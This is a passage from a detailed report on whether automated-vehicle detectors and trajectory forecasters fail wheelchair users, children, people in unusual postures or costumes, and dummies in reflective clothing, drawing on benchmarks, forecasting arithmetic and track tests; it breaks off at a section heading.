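The account also includes no comparison. The models might have proceeded even if the person had been walking into the road, or rolling forward into it in a wheelchair. If so, the backward movement did not cause the result.

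Rising confidence has at least two other possible causes. If the later models still did not detect her, they would have treated the intersection as empty, and a model with more training on empty intersections would be more confident about driving through one. The usual training procedures also push a model's scores closer to 1 on examples it already gets right, which can raise its scores on unfamiliar images even if it has learned nothing about wheelchairs.

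One could separate these explanations by filming the same person at the same crossing, rolling into the road once backward and once forward. A model that stops only when she rolls forward has a problem with direction. If it stops in neither case, it has probably failed to detect her or doesn't treat her as something to avoid.

The result is also limited because a test from 2013 or 2015 predates the datasets and large driving models covered so far in this report. Treviranus said in the This is HCD interview that the systems have "progressed a bit" but that developers have still not addressed the problem. She could be right, but showing that would require a test on current models.

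### How more data can worsen the forecast for one person

The effect she describes is possible in principle, and a very simple forecaster is enough to produce it. Suppose the forecaster knows only which way earlier wheelchair users went. It begins with a uniform prior, meaning that it treats every possible share of forward travellers, from none to all, as equally likely. If *f* of the *n* tracks it has seen went forward, the probability that the next person goes forward is

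$$P(\text{forward}) = \frac{f+1}{n+2}$$

After 8 tracks that all go forward, this gives forward travel a probability of 9/10, or 0.90. After 1,000 tracks of which 10 go backward, it gives 991/1,002, or 0.989. The forecaster therefore assigns backward travel a lower probability after ten examples of it than after none.

The effect on accuracy is clearest in the logarithmic loss, a penalty that developers commonly minimise when they train models to output probabilities. It equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened, so a confident mistake produces a large penalty. The averages below assume that 1 in 100 wheelchair users travels backward.

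| | After 8 tracks | After 1,000 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of forward travel | 0.90 | 0.989 |
| Probability of backward travel | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| Loss for a person going forward | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Loss for a person going backward | 2.30 | 4.51 |
| Average loss | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The average loss has fallen by more than half, but the loss for the person going backward has almost doubled. A developer who looks only at the average will conclude that the new data helped, and for wheelchair users as a group it did. The forecast is also well calibrated, since about 99 in 100 wheelchair users go forward.

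Treviranus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*, argues that even with "full and fair proportional representation" of disabled people in training data, the machine's output will still follow the statistical average. This is true of a forecaster that only counts past cases. The 1,000 tracks include backward travellers in exact proportion to their numbers, so the forecast gives backward travel a probability of about 1 in 100.

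The oversampling in the podcast version, which means showing a model the same rare examples several times, could make matters worse. If developers included each of the eight forward tracks ten times and the forecaster treated the copies as new people, the probability of forward travel would rise to 81/82, or 0.988. That is almost as high as the probability from the 1,000 real tracks, even though the copies add no new information.

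Even so, the forecast alone would not justify driving on. If a planner is set to count hitting a person as 1,000 times worse than stopping unnecessarily, it should stop whenever the chance of a collision exceeds about 1 in 1,000. A 1.1 per cent chance that the person is rolling into the car's path is eleven times that threshold. A car that drives on at this level of risk has either a planner that discards unlikely outcomes or a forecast far more extreme than the data warrant.

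### How observed motion can correct the forecast

The forecaster above does not use observations of the person whose movement it predicts. A vehicle can observe which way she moves, and these observations quickly outweigh what it has learned about other wheelchair users.

Start with a prior probability of 1 in 100 that she is travelling backward, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose each measurement of her motion is 20 times as likely if she is travelling backward as if she is travelling forward, and that the measurements are independent. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by 20 each time:

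$$\text{odds after } k \text{ observations} = \frac{1}{99} \times 20^k$$

The odds are 20 to 99 after one observation (a probability of about 0.17), 400 to 99 after two (0.80), and 8,000 to 99 after three (0.99).

The figure of 20 to 1 is plausible. A person rolling at one metre per second moves 10 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If the vehicle measures that shift with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is about 8 centimetres, a measurement equal to the true shift favours the true direction by about 20 to 1. At ten measurements a second, three observations take 0.3 seconds, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about four metres in that time.

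The assumption that measurement errors are independent is the weaker one. If an error persists across measurements, for instance because the tracker is following the wrong part of the wheelchair, the second and third observations add little information and the probability might stay near 0.17.

The same arithmetic shows that a large dataset need not matter much. Suppose the forecaster had seen 10,000 wheelchair users, all moving forward, and so began with a probability of 1 in 10,002 for backward travel. The probability would reach 0.44 after three observations and 0.94 after four. The vehicle would need one or two more measurements than it would without that experience, which would take a fraction of a second.

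A neural network may not make this update, because nothing in its design requires it to multiply odds. It learns whatever mapping from inputs to forecasts gives a low loss on the training data. Wheelchairs in that data nearly always move the way they face, so the network can get a low loss by relying on either orientation or motion. It could easily come to depend on orientation, which is visible in a single frame, whereas motion takes several frames to measure and is noisy for slow-moving people. Training would not correct this without examples in which the two cues indicate different directions.

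The network may also have learned to give less weight to a measured velocity that disagrees with the heading. When a slow pedestrian's measured velocity points backward, the cause is often a measurement error, so discounting it can lower the network's loss. But detectors also sometimes get an object's heading wrong by half a turn, and a network trained on their output could instead have learned to rely on motion over heading.

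If the training data contain no backward travel, the network may in effect give it a probability of zero. Bayes' rule cannot then raise that probability, since zero multiplied by 20 is still zero. The uniform prior in the earlier calculation avoids this by keeping the probability of every direction above zero, but a network is not guaranteed to do the same.

Researchers could test whether a predictor relies on motion or heading without filming anyone. They could rotate the heading of every pedestrian track in Argoverse 2 by 180 degrees, keep the positions and velocities the same, and measure how much the forecasts change. The forecasts should barely change if the predictor relies on motion, and should shift toward the opposite direction if it relies on heading.

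### Whether more data can solve the problem

Whittaker and colleagues draw a sweeping conclusion from the test: "No amount of 'additional data' can solve this problem." They argue that more data only reinforces the model of what is normal, so people outside it become more extreme outliers.

The 1,000-track calculation supports this claim if "additional data" means more of the same mixture. As a claim about any data, it is too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere in the report that a pedestrian recognition system trained without images of wheelchair users will probably fail to recognise them as pedestrians. That statement implies that including such images would help.

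Developers can choose to add data that targets a known disparity. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, 2018) gives an example from face analysis, where researchers had found much higher error rates for black women than for white men. IBM then balanced its training data and reduced the gap in its own system by a factor of about ten. The figure comes from IBM, where Trewin worked.

Targeted data on backward travel helps only if the model can distinguish wheelchair users who will go backward from those who won't. If developers added 490 tracks of people rolling backward to the earlier 1,000, the counting forecaster would give every wheelchair user a 34 per cent chance of going backward, when the true share is 1 in 100. Its forecasts would improve for Treviranus's friend but become much worse for almost everyone else.

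The forecast changes if the model can use the person's posture as a cue. Pushing with the feet is not enough to indicate backward travel, because many people who do so travel forward, but someone who also looks over their shoulder, as Adam does, is probably going backward. If developers filmed 100 people in that posture and 95 travelled backward, the same formula would give a probability of 0.94 that the next one would too, and the forecast for other wheelchair users would not change.

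Treviranus has proposed changing the data with a method she calls the "lawnmower of justice". In *We Count*, she explains that it removes the top of the bell curve, so that people no longer gain an advantage from resembling many others. According to the D2L post, the method allows only a small number of repeats of any data element, and a model may therefore take longer to reach useful decisions.

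In the earlier example, capping the forward tracks at 20 while keeping the 10 backward ones would raise the forecaster's probability of backward travel from 0.011 to 0.34. One observation of motion favoring backward travel by 20 to 1 would then raise it to 0.91, compared with less than 0.2 without the cap. But the average loss would rise from 0.06 to 0.43, and the car would often brake for wheelchair users who were moving away from it. That trade-off may be worthwhile near a crossing. Treviranus calls the method a very early model and gives no figures for the benefits she lists, such as better responses to the unexpected.

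Her proposal also narrows the disagreement, because Treviranus accepts that data are relevant. She objects to collecting more data in the usual proportions and then optimising for the average.

Whittaker and colleagues also point out in the AI Now report that disability covers a vast and changing range of conditions, including asthma and depression, and that no list of categories will capture it. This is a serious problem for some uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. It matters less for driving, because a car can measure where people are and where they are going without determining whether they are disabled.

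Predicting from observed motion also avoids some of the risks of collecting data, because it requires no information about a person's disabilities. Moura wants datasets to represent disabled people better, but warns that they already face excess surveillance and that information about their disabilities can expose them to discrimination.

Motion cannot help a vehicle predict where a person will go before they start to move. Someone may be waiting at the kerb with their back to the road, about to push off, and the vehicle can rely only on their posture, their orientation and what it has learned from other people. Targeted data would be most useful in this situation. An erratic path like Adam's is also hard to predict, because extending his current velocity for several seconds would give a poor forecast even if the initial direction were right.

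The strangers who push Adam back onto the sidewalk see that he is moving backward into the road, but they wrongly think he doesn't mean to. The same mistake would be harmless in a driver, because anyone who thinks a wheelchair is rolling out of control toward their car will brake. An automated vehicle could also get his intentions wrong and still keep him safe, as long as it predicted his path correctly.

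No targeted dataset will include every unusual way of moving. Trewin accepts that better representation would improve some aspects of fairness, but writes that "there will always be outlier individuals". There may be too few people with a given type and severity of disability for a model to find a pattern, and training procedures often treat their data as noise. She therefore recommends developing methods that recognise and handle outliers.

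Whether such a method would work for the wheelchair user moving backward depends on what it examines. Only the combination of her orientation and motion is unusual, so any single image shows an ordinary person in an ordinary wheelchair. A check that compares camera images with the training data could therefore pass every frame, provided the data included wheelchair users.

A vehicle could detect that combination by comparing its forecasts with what happens next. If it predicts that she will roll away at one metre per second and she approaches at the same speed, the forecast is wrong by a metre after half a second, far more than an 8-centimetre measurement error can explain. This check could work even if the vehicle had never encountered anyone like her. The vehicle would then need to treat its forecasts for her as unreliable and respond more safely, such as by slowing down.

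## Detector benchmarks on mobility aids, posture and body size

Treviranus's account leaves open whether the models failed to detect her friend or detected her and mispredicted her path. Detection benchmarks can test only for the first failure, by comparing a detector's boxes with boxes annotators drew by hand.

### Nine kinds of pedestrian in a Montréal car park

*PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) presents the newest benchmark of this kind, the Polytechnique Montréal Mobility Aids dataset. The researchers filmed graduate students in a university car park with a camera on a four-metre pole. The students, none of whom uses a mobility aid in daily life, took turns using three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. The team made all three recordings on the same day and labelled more than 28,000 frames.

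The labels divide people into nine categories. Four cover pedestrians without an aid, cane users, people walking with a walker and people resting with a walker. The other five involve wheelchairs. One is for a person alone in a wheelchair, and another is for a person pushing an empty wheelchair. Where one person pushed another, the annotators drew three overlapping boxes, one around the pair, one around the pusher and one around the person in the chair.

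The team took seven detectors already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained them further on these categories. YOLOX, which processes each image in a single pass, had the highest mean score by a narrow margin. Its average precision, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the labelled box by at least half, was 88.9 for wheelchair users on their own, 97.6 for those being pushed by someone else, and 66.2 for pedestrians without an aid. It scored only 16.2 for cane users, and none of the seven detectors scored above 26.5 for that group.

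The low cane score probably results mostly from misclassification rather than missed people. According to Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, all the detectors often confused cane users with pedestrians who had no aid, presumably because a cane is thin. Each error lowers the score of both classes, so the 66.2 for ordinary pedestrians doesn't mean that YOLOX missed a third of them.

The other substantial confusion was between wheelchair users and walker users. The team mentions no confusion between people who propel their own wheelchairs and people who are pushed. The wheelchair category with the lowest scores was the empty chair being pushed, on which YOLOX scored 39.5 and Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, scored 61.3. The team suggests that detectors may mistake this for a pair of people. But YOLOX scored 98.3 on pairs, which would be hard to achieve if it confidently labelled many empty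 chairs as pairs. A person pushing an empty wheelchair also looks a lot like a person using a walker, and that may account for more of the errors.

For a car, the type of error matters more than how often it occurs. Braking for an empty wheelchair delays the car slightly, whereas treating an occupied one as empty could mean the car fails to register a person. The score of 97.6 for people in pushed wheelchairs suggests that YOLOX rarely missed them in this car park.

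On a stricter measure of precision, which averages over several overlap requirements, YOLOX's score fell from 56.0 for people in full view to 13.4 for people partly hidden. Its average recall rose slightly, from 80.2 to 85.3, so it still found most of the partly hidden people. Precision may have fallen because of the scoring method. If only hidden people count as targets, correct boxes around everyone else can be counted as false alarms. The results for the "full" occlusion group are even harder to interpret, because it includes people who were merely standing in a tree's shadow.

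The test set is also less varied than its size suggests. The about 77,000 boxes in its 5,156 frames track only 52 labelled objects, and two people with a wheelchair count as three. Most test frames come from the second recording. The rest come from the third, which also supplied more than half of the training frames.

This overlap may explain much of the difference in the tracking results. The team ran three trackers on the output of the five best detectors and scored them with HOTA, roughly the geometric mean of how well a system finds people and how consistently it gives each one the same identity. The choice of tracker made little difference. The best combination scored 79.4 on the third recording but 54.9 on the second, where it assigned 451 identities to 35 objects. Some of those identities must have been false alarms, but many were probably the same people counted again under new identities.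 A vehicle can use observed motion to correct a bad forecast only if it links successive measurements to the same person, so broken tracks would weaken that correction.

### Wheelchair users in the Graz and Bowling Green datasets

An earlier dataset from Graz University of Technology can be used to distinguish people a detector misses from those it mislabels. Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues described it in *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset to Improve Traffic Safety* (2023). They wanted to help traffic cameras recognise people with impaired mobility, who may react more slowly or have smaller silhouettes. They filmed 34 able-bodied participants at a campus crossroads with an elevated camera, on three days in summer and autumn. The 12,186 frames show pedestrians without aids and pedestrians using wheelchairs, rollators, crutches and canes.

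The accompanying poster, *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset of Mobility Aid Users*, gives results for several sizes of YOLOv5, another single-pass detector, trained on these classes. The largest version missed 2.4 per cent of wheelchair users and misclassified another 0.9 per cent, while it missed 4.8 per cent of pedestrians without an aid. It missed only 1.7 per cent of cane users but misclassified 34.1 per cent, and it missed 0.9 per cent of crutch users but misclassified 29.0 per cent.

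The poster also reports a test in which 11 image classifiers received the hand-drawn boxes and only had to name the class. All 11 named at least 98.9 per cent of wheelchair users correctly. The best reached 81 per cent for crutch users and 85 per cent for cane users. This supports the view that the Montréal cane scores reflect naming errors. Such errors are mild, though they may lead a car to overestimate how fast someone on crutches can cross.

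Mohr and colleagues also trained their models with the classes arranged in a hierarchy. For the largest model, this cut false alarms from 609 to 226, but increased the number of missed people from 227 to 264 and the share of people assigned the wrong class from 9.8 to 14.1 per cent. That seems a poor trade-off for an automated vehicle, unless the false alarms were causing dangerous braking.

For *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, Sharma, Hade and Tian (2024) collected 2,000 public-domain images, mainly from the internet, instead of using actors. Their Bowling Green Vulnerable Pedestrian dataset (BGVP) has 5,932 bounding boxes in four classes: children without a disability, elderly people without a disability, people with a disability, and everyone else. The disability class has 942 boxes and covers anyone with a visible mobility aid, including scooters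 and canes.

All five detectors that Sharma and colleagues trained scored highest on people with disabilities. On the strict measure, YOLOX reached 68.0 for this class, against 56.4 for children, 52.4 for elderly people and 47.8 for the remaining pedestrians. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the regular shapes of wheelchairs and canes helped. The comparison somewhat overstates the detectors' advantage on this class, because the other classes depend on guessing ages. The first author decided who looked 50 or older, and two of the detectors often labelled elderly people as non-vulnerable. The annotators also skipped people who were too small to identify, and the 196 test images would contain only about 90 people with disabilities if the classes were spread evenly.

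Later work still does not provide images taken from a car on a street. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) concerns intersections with traffic lights. Its survey of earlier data includes more than 17,000 indoor images with depth measurements, from places such as hospitals, and a set of 5,819 images for which researchers detected people and mobility aids separately and then paired them by distance. Separate detection has a safety advantage, because an error about the aid leaves the box around the person intact. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau also mention a recent, non-public set of about 2,800 images by Dávila-Soberón and colleagues.

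In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) examine whether a vehicle could tell a manual wheelchair from a powered one before its user boards. They trained classifiers on 4,362 images and tested them on photographs from 109 separate groups, so that the same chair would not appear in both sets. The best classifier was right 92.1 per cent of the time, with a recall of 94.8 per cent for manual chairs and 83.7 per cent for powered ones. Heavy blur cut its balanced score (macro-F1) from 0.89 to between 0.60 and 0.76, depending on when they applied it. They excluded 75 images from the Montréal dataset because annotators agreed that the chairs looked powered, which contradicted that dataset's description of them as self-propelled.

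### A detector without wheelchair training

Results are very different for detectors with no special training on mobility aids. In *DiverSim*, Iñiguez de Gordoa, Hormaetxea and colleagues (2025) built a simulator that fills streets with pedestrians of varied age, gender, ethnicity and mobility. They used it to make 1,000 images of people at a zebra crossing on a sunny day, seen from the front camera of a stationary vehicle. They then ran the small version of YOLOv5 on these images. The model had been trained only on COCO, which puts every person in one class.

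The detector missed 48.7 per cent of wheelchair users and 29.1 per cent of people without a mobility aid. It missed users of other aids at about the same rate as people without one: 25.8 per cent of those with white canes, 27.5 per cent of those on crutches and 31.2 per cent of those with walking sticks. The evaluation excluded the smallest bounding boxes, so distant figures a few pixels high do not explain the higher miss rate for wheelchair users.

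The small YOLOv5 model also appears in the Graz results, where it missed 2.7 per cent of wheelchair users and 5.5 per cent of ordinary pedestrians after training on both. These rates are not directly comparable with those from the simulation, since the images and probably the thresholds differ. But in Graz the model was about half as likely to miss a wheelchair user as an ordinary pedestrian, while in the simulation it was 1.7 times as likely.

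Training is the obvious explanation, but the simulation also has weaknesses. Its wheelchair users all share one animation that the team made in-house, so a flaw in it would affect all of them. The bounding boxes could also contribute. If the simulator's box covers the person and the chair but the detector's box covers only the person, the overlap may fall below half, and a person the detector found would be counted as missed. Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues suggest limited training data and the lower, seated posture as causes, and warn that synthetic images differ from real ones.

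The lidar detectors tested on Argoverse 2 fall between these cases. They had trained on far fewer wheelchairs than pedestrians, and they scored much lower on wheelchairs. In the Graz training set, by contrast, more than one box in six was a wheelchair user. Together, the results suggest that the shape of a wheelchair user is not inherently hard to detect, but that a detector can still do badly if its developers give it few examples.

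### Legs, elbows and hidden joints

Posture affects detection even among people who are standing or walking. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 194,909 pedestrians in images recorded by vehicles in 31 European cities. The team sorted people by posture automatically, using the angles between 17 joints that annotators had already marked on each person. They compared eight detectors, five of them specialised in pedestrians.

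At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5 per cent of people on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people whose legs were straight and close together than for people with a bent knee or spread legs, and 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for those with a bent elbow. People seen from the side had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than those facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than those facing away. The side-view result matters most for safety because drivers see people crossing the road from the side.

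These gaps may arise because limbs held away from the body make a more recognisable outline, while someone standing still with their arms at their sides looks more like a post. Rarity is a less plausible explanation, because the detectors missed people with straight arms more often than people with bent arms, even though straight arms were three times as common in the data. The back view was also the rarest and the easiest to detect.

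Hidden joints had a larger effect, as the following average increases in the miss rate show:

- ankles or knees: about 23 points
- hips: about 18 points
- shoulders, elbows or wrists: 11 to 13 points
- eyes, ears or nose: 4 to 6 points

These increases do not isolate the effect of each joint, because a parked car that hides someone's ankles usually hides their knees too. The figures for legs therefore partly reflect how much of the person is hidden. Still, a person visible only from the waist up was much harder to detect than one whose head was hidden.

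The effect of hidden ankles varied greatly between detectors. Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight, missed 5.6 per cent of people overall, and hidden ankles added about 6 points. The larger general-purpose version of YOLOv12 missed 18.9 per cent overall, and hidden ankles added about 33 points. Further training of the smaller version on CityPersons cut the increase from hidden ankles from 32.7 to 20.9 points, but its overall miss rate at this threshold rose from 19.8 to 22.9 per cent.

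These findings cannot be applied to wheelchair users because the study has no category for sitting or lying. A seated person has bent knees and would fall into the group that detectors find more easily, but nearly everyone else in that group is walking, so its miss rate reflects people in mid-stride. The bent-elbow group includes people pushing carts, but Khoshkdahan and colleagues do not separate them from people holding phones.

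### People sitting, crouching or lying down

Researchers have built datasets for lower postures, mostly outside ordinary street driving. The largest, *PPD* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), is for automated parking. It contains more than 330,000 images from 12 car parks in three cities, filmed in the morning and evening with fisheye lenses, which cover a wide area close to the vehicle. One part shows people standing, sitting, squatting and bending over. Another, with about 116,000 images, shows only people lying down, whom the team considers most at risk. Detectors trained on public datasets did worse on these images than a detector trained from scratch on *PPD*. Fisheye distortion and dim light probably contributed to the gap, along with posture.

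*Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) describes a farm dataset that includes people who cannot get out of a vehicle's way. Its orchard recordings show people falling into the vehicle's path and a mannequin already lying there. These unusual poses make up about a sixth of the apple-orchard data and a seventeenth of the orange-grove data. The bounding boxes around fallen people are wider than they are tall, unlike those around ordinary pedestrians, and tall grass often hides part of the body. *Expecting the Unexpected* also covers falls, and the test half of its dataset has fewer than 500 images in total.

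The most direct evidence for roads comes from *Fallen person detection for autonomous driving*, which describes itself as the first study of the problem on real driving roads. Its detector, trained on synthetic images, reached an average precision of 81.5 and 75.3 on two sets of real images, compared with 52.8 and 54.3 for the baseline. As with wheelchairs, suitable training examples made a large difference, but even the better detector was far from perfect.

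### Children and adults

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four driving datasets. Their 2024 revision uses labels for 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 23.8 per cent of the adults and 43.9 per cent of the children. Every detector missed children more often than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

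The detectors that were best at finding adults had the largest relative gaps between adults and children. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2 per cent of adults and 26.1 per cent of children, a rate five times as high. PRNet, a specialised pedestrian detector, missed 44.7 per cent of adults and 61.3 per cent of children. Because children made up only 3 per cent of the people with age labels, a detector can miss a large share of them and still have a low overall miss rate.

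The average miss rate for children rose from 41.3 per cent by day to 63.2 per cent at night, and for adults from 18.8 to 37.7 per cent. The night-time figures for children are based on about 70 individuals, so each child missed adds more than a percentage point to a detector's miss rate.

Li and colleagues found much smaller overall differences by gender (1.2 percentage points) and skin tone (0.4 points), and neither was significant. At night, however, the miss rate was 3.4 points higher for women than for men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors.

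The team attributes the age gap partly to size, because children have smaller bounding boxes, as do the people detectors miss. If size is the main cause, detectors might also miss seated adults more often, since they are shorter than standing adults. But the comparison did not match children with adults of the same height in the image, so it cannot separate the effect of size from that of body shape or a shortage of children in the training data. In the pose study, the gaps for legs, elbows and viewing direction persisted after small figures were excluded, so size is not the only factor.

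### From the benchmark to the street

The table gives one main comparison from each study with usable figures. Average precision (AP) and miss rates measure different things, and even scores on the same measure are not comparable across datasets.

| Study | Images | Training on the group? | Result for the group | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau | 28,000, pole in a car park | Yes | Wheelchair alone: AP 88.9; cane: 16.2 | No aid: AP 66.2 |
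| Mohr and colleagues | 12,186, elevated camera | Yes | Wheelchair: 2.4% missed; cane: 1.7% | No aid: 4.8% missed |
| Sharma and colleagues | 2,000, mostly from the web | Yes | Visible disability: strict AP 68.0 | Non-vulnerable: 47.8 |
| Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues | 1,000, simulated car camera | No special training | Wheelchair: 48.7% missed | No aid: 29.1% missed |
| Khoshkdahan and colleagues | 34,720, car cameras | No special training | Straight, close legs: 6.8 points more missed | Bent or spread legs |
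| *Fallen person detection for autonomous driving* | Two sets of road images | Yes, synthetic | Fallen person: AP 81.5 and 75.3 | Baseline: 52.8 and 54.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 8,311, car cameras | No special training | Children: 43.9% missed | Adults: 23.8% missed |

The two campus datasets rely on able-bodied actors. A student in a borrowed wheelchair may not sit or move like someone who has used their own for years. Neither dataset has a category for people who travel backward. The datasets also include little variety in equipment. Ahmed and colleagues point out that real wheelchairs vary in frame and propulsion, and that bags and accessories can hide their distinctive parts. A detector trained on three chairs in Montréal may have learned features specific to those chairs. Researchers could check this by training on two of them and testing on the third.

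Elevated cameras also make the task easier. Suppose a car with a roof 1.5 metres high stands ten metres from the camera, and a wheelchair user whose head reaches 1.3 metres above the ground is two metres beyond it. A camera on a four-metre pole can see over the roof down to one metre above the ground at that distance, so the top 30 centimetres of the person are visible. A car's camera 1.5 metres above the road would see the head of a standing adult there but no part of the wheelchair user, and training on pole images would not change that.

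Most of these results count errors image by image, but a car captures many images of the same person as it approaches. If errors were independent, a detector that misses 48.7 per cent of wheelchair users in each image would miss the same person in ten consecutive images in fewer than one in a thousand encounters. Real errors are far from independent, because the chair, posture and lighting change little within a second. In the worst case, the detector misses the same half of wheelchair users in every image. The benchmarks do not show where a real system would fall between these extremes.

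None of the detectors in this section is a company's complete system. Deployed robotaxis combine cameras with lidar and radar, which may detect a solid object that the camera model misses. A research model's miss rate, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular robotaxi would hit someone.

The tables for the Montréal, Graz and Bowling Green datasets report scores only for detectors already trained on the groups in question, so they lack the most useful comparison for judging the effect of training. Testing the same detectors before that training, with every person in a single class, would show how often they miss real wheelchair users. It would also test whether the gap found in the DiverSim simulation exists outside it.

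## Track tests and developers' trials with costumes and clothing

Track tests can show whether a car would brake, which detection benchmarks cannot do because they use recorded images. Safety organisations have run track tests with dummies in several kinds of clothing. Developers have also held trials with people in costumes, but have published far less about the results.

### Costumed children around Google's parked cars

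In October 2015, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, asked employees' children to walk around its parked cars in their Halloween costumes. Waymo's *Making sure our software won’t get spooked by vampires* (2015) says this gave the sensors and software extra practice at recognising children in odd costumes. IndustryWeek's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children* (2015) reports that the costumes included an Angry Bird, a papier-mâché planet Jupiter and a video game character made of painted cardboard boxes.

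A Google spokesman told IndustryWeek that the car sorted every object into one of four classes: pedestrian, cycle, vehicle or other object. The car then used the object's class, speed, direction and any erratic movement to predict what the object would do next. The most dangerous label for a child dressed as a stack of boxes would probably be "other object", because the software might predict that the child would stay still.

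Google does not seem to have published how many of the children its software labelled correctly, before or after the extra practice. The event was more a way to collect data than a test. The cars were parked, so they did not have to brake, and the children were presumably close by, where sensors capture the most detail. Google could still have measured the effect of the costumes by recording the same children at the same distances in ordinary clothes and comparing the labels.

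Google also said that it taught its cars to drive more cautiously around children, whether or not they are in costume. That caution depends on the software recognizing a pedestrian as a child, which a tall hat or a large box could make harder.

### Inflatable dinosaurs and later Halloweens

In 2019, Waymo published a Halloween post with video of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes, filmed by one of its cars in Arizona. The company said its system recognises when something strange is going on, such as a group of dinosaurs dancing on a corner, and proceeds more cautiously. This claim differs from the 2015 one, because a car can slow down for a strange scene without identifying the dinosaurs as people.

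The post gives no error rates, and a car passing people on a corner does not have to stop for them. Waymo also promised that its trained drivers would be extra vigilant that week, so at least some of its cars had a person on board who could correct a mistake.

Many robotaxis on the road at Halloween 2026 had no driver. Lautier (2026) reports in *Tesla lâche un Cybercab plein de squelettes dans Austin pour Halloween* that Tesla had registered nearly 320 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, in Austin by mid-October. In 2015, Google had 48 cars on public streets, all with test drivers, according to *Google’s Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* (Korosec, 2015).

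For Halloween publicity in 2026, Waymo dressed some of its cars as pumpkins (Schwartz, *Waymos Dressing Up For Halloween As Pumpkins*, 2026) and Tesla filmed a Cybercab driving two plastic skeletons around (NDTV, *Tesla Marks Halloween With Cybercab Taking Skeletons For A Ride*, 2026). Waymo, Tesla and Zoox do not appear to have published figures in 2025 or 2026 on how well their cars recognise people in costume. Waymo could probably produce such figures from its records, since its cars must have passed thousands of trick-or-treaters.

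### What a costume hides from a camera, and what lidar still registers

A camera-based detector learns patterns common to most pictures of people, such as a head above shoulders and two legs that open and close. An inflatable dinosaur costume adds a second, larger head above the wearer's and a tail behind. A box costume replaces the shoulders with straight edges. A long robe hides the legs, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed far more people when something hid their ankles or knees. Colour probably matters less in daylight, because people wear every colour, but a black costume at night may barely stand out from the road.

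Lidar should still detect a solid shape, but less clearly at greater distances. Suppose a lidar sends out pulses 0.2 degrees apart, both horizontally and vertically. At 20 metres the pulses land about 7 centimetres apart, and a child in a box costume 1.2 metres tall and half a metre wide reflects about 120 of them. At 60 metres only about 14 hit the costume. The 120 reflections are enough to show that something the size of a child is moving at walking pace, even if the classifier cannot identify it. Radar can also help, because its waves pass through thin cloth and reflect off the body underneath.

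Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, unlike Waymo's, according to Fox News' *The robotaxi price war has started. Here's everything you need to know* (2026). Software can estimate distance from camera images, but a Tesla has no separate sensor to check the estimate against. Costumes therefore seem more likely to cause trouble for a Tesla than for a Waymo, though this is an inference from how the sensors work, and a trial with costumes could prove it wrong.

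Some Halloween videos appear to show Teslas making the opposite mistake. Gizmodo described an influencer's clip in which a Tesla apparently mistook headstones for pedestrians at night. Gulf News' *Teslas driving through cemeteries 'pick up human bodies'* cited unnamed experts who blamed camera-only sensing for such errors. These clips are weak evidence, but the mistake is plausible, since a headstone is upright and about as tall as a small child. It is also safer than missing a real person, and a detector that classifies headstones as people will probably also detect more people in strange costumes.

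### Reflective clothing on the test track

Tests with clothing have measured collision rates for cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which assists a human driver, but not for driverless cars. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs from 2023: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. They ran the tests for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund.

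Each car approached a crosswalk at night at 40 kilometres per hour while an adult dummy crossed from one side or the other. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- black clothing
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints
- white clothing

The team tested each outfit with low beams and no street lighting, with 10 lux of added light, and with 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends for crosswalks. They also tested the black outfit with high beams and no street lighting.

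The cars hit the dummy in 59 per cent of the 167 runs. The CR-V hit it in 84 per cent of its 55 runs, the CX-5 in 88 per cent of its 59, and the Forester in one of its 53. The table shows how much the CR-V and CX-5 systems slowed the cars on average with low beams, using figures from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Car and added light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
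|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The runs with and without strips give the clearest comparison, because the clothing underneath was the same. With 20 lux of added light, the CX-5 slowed by 84 per cent before reaching a dummy in plain black, but did not slow at all when the dummy had strips. The Forester stopped in time in every run except one with strips and 10 lux, in which it still slowed by more than 80 per cent.

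Smaller differences in the table may be noise, because each figure averages only about four runs. For example, the CR-V appeared to detect a white outfit better in 10 lux than in 20, which would be odd if it were a real effect. The zeros for the strips are less likely to be noise, since they recur at every light level in both cars.

### Why reflective strips might confuse the system

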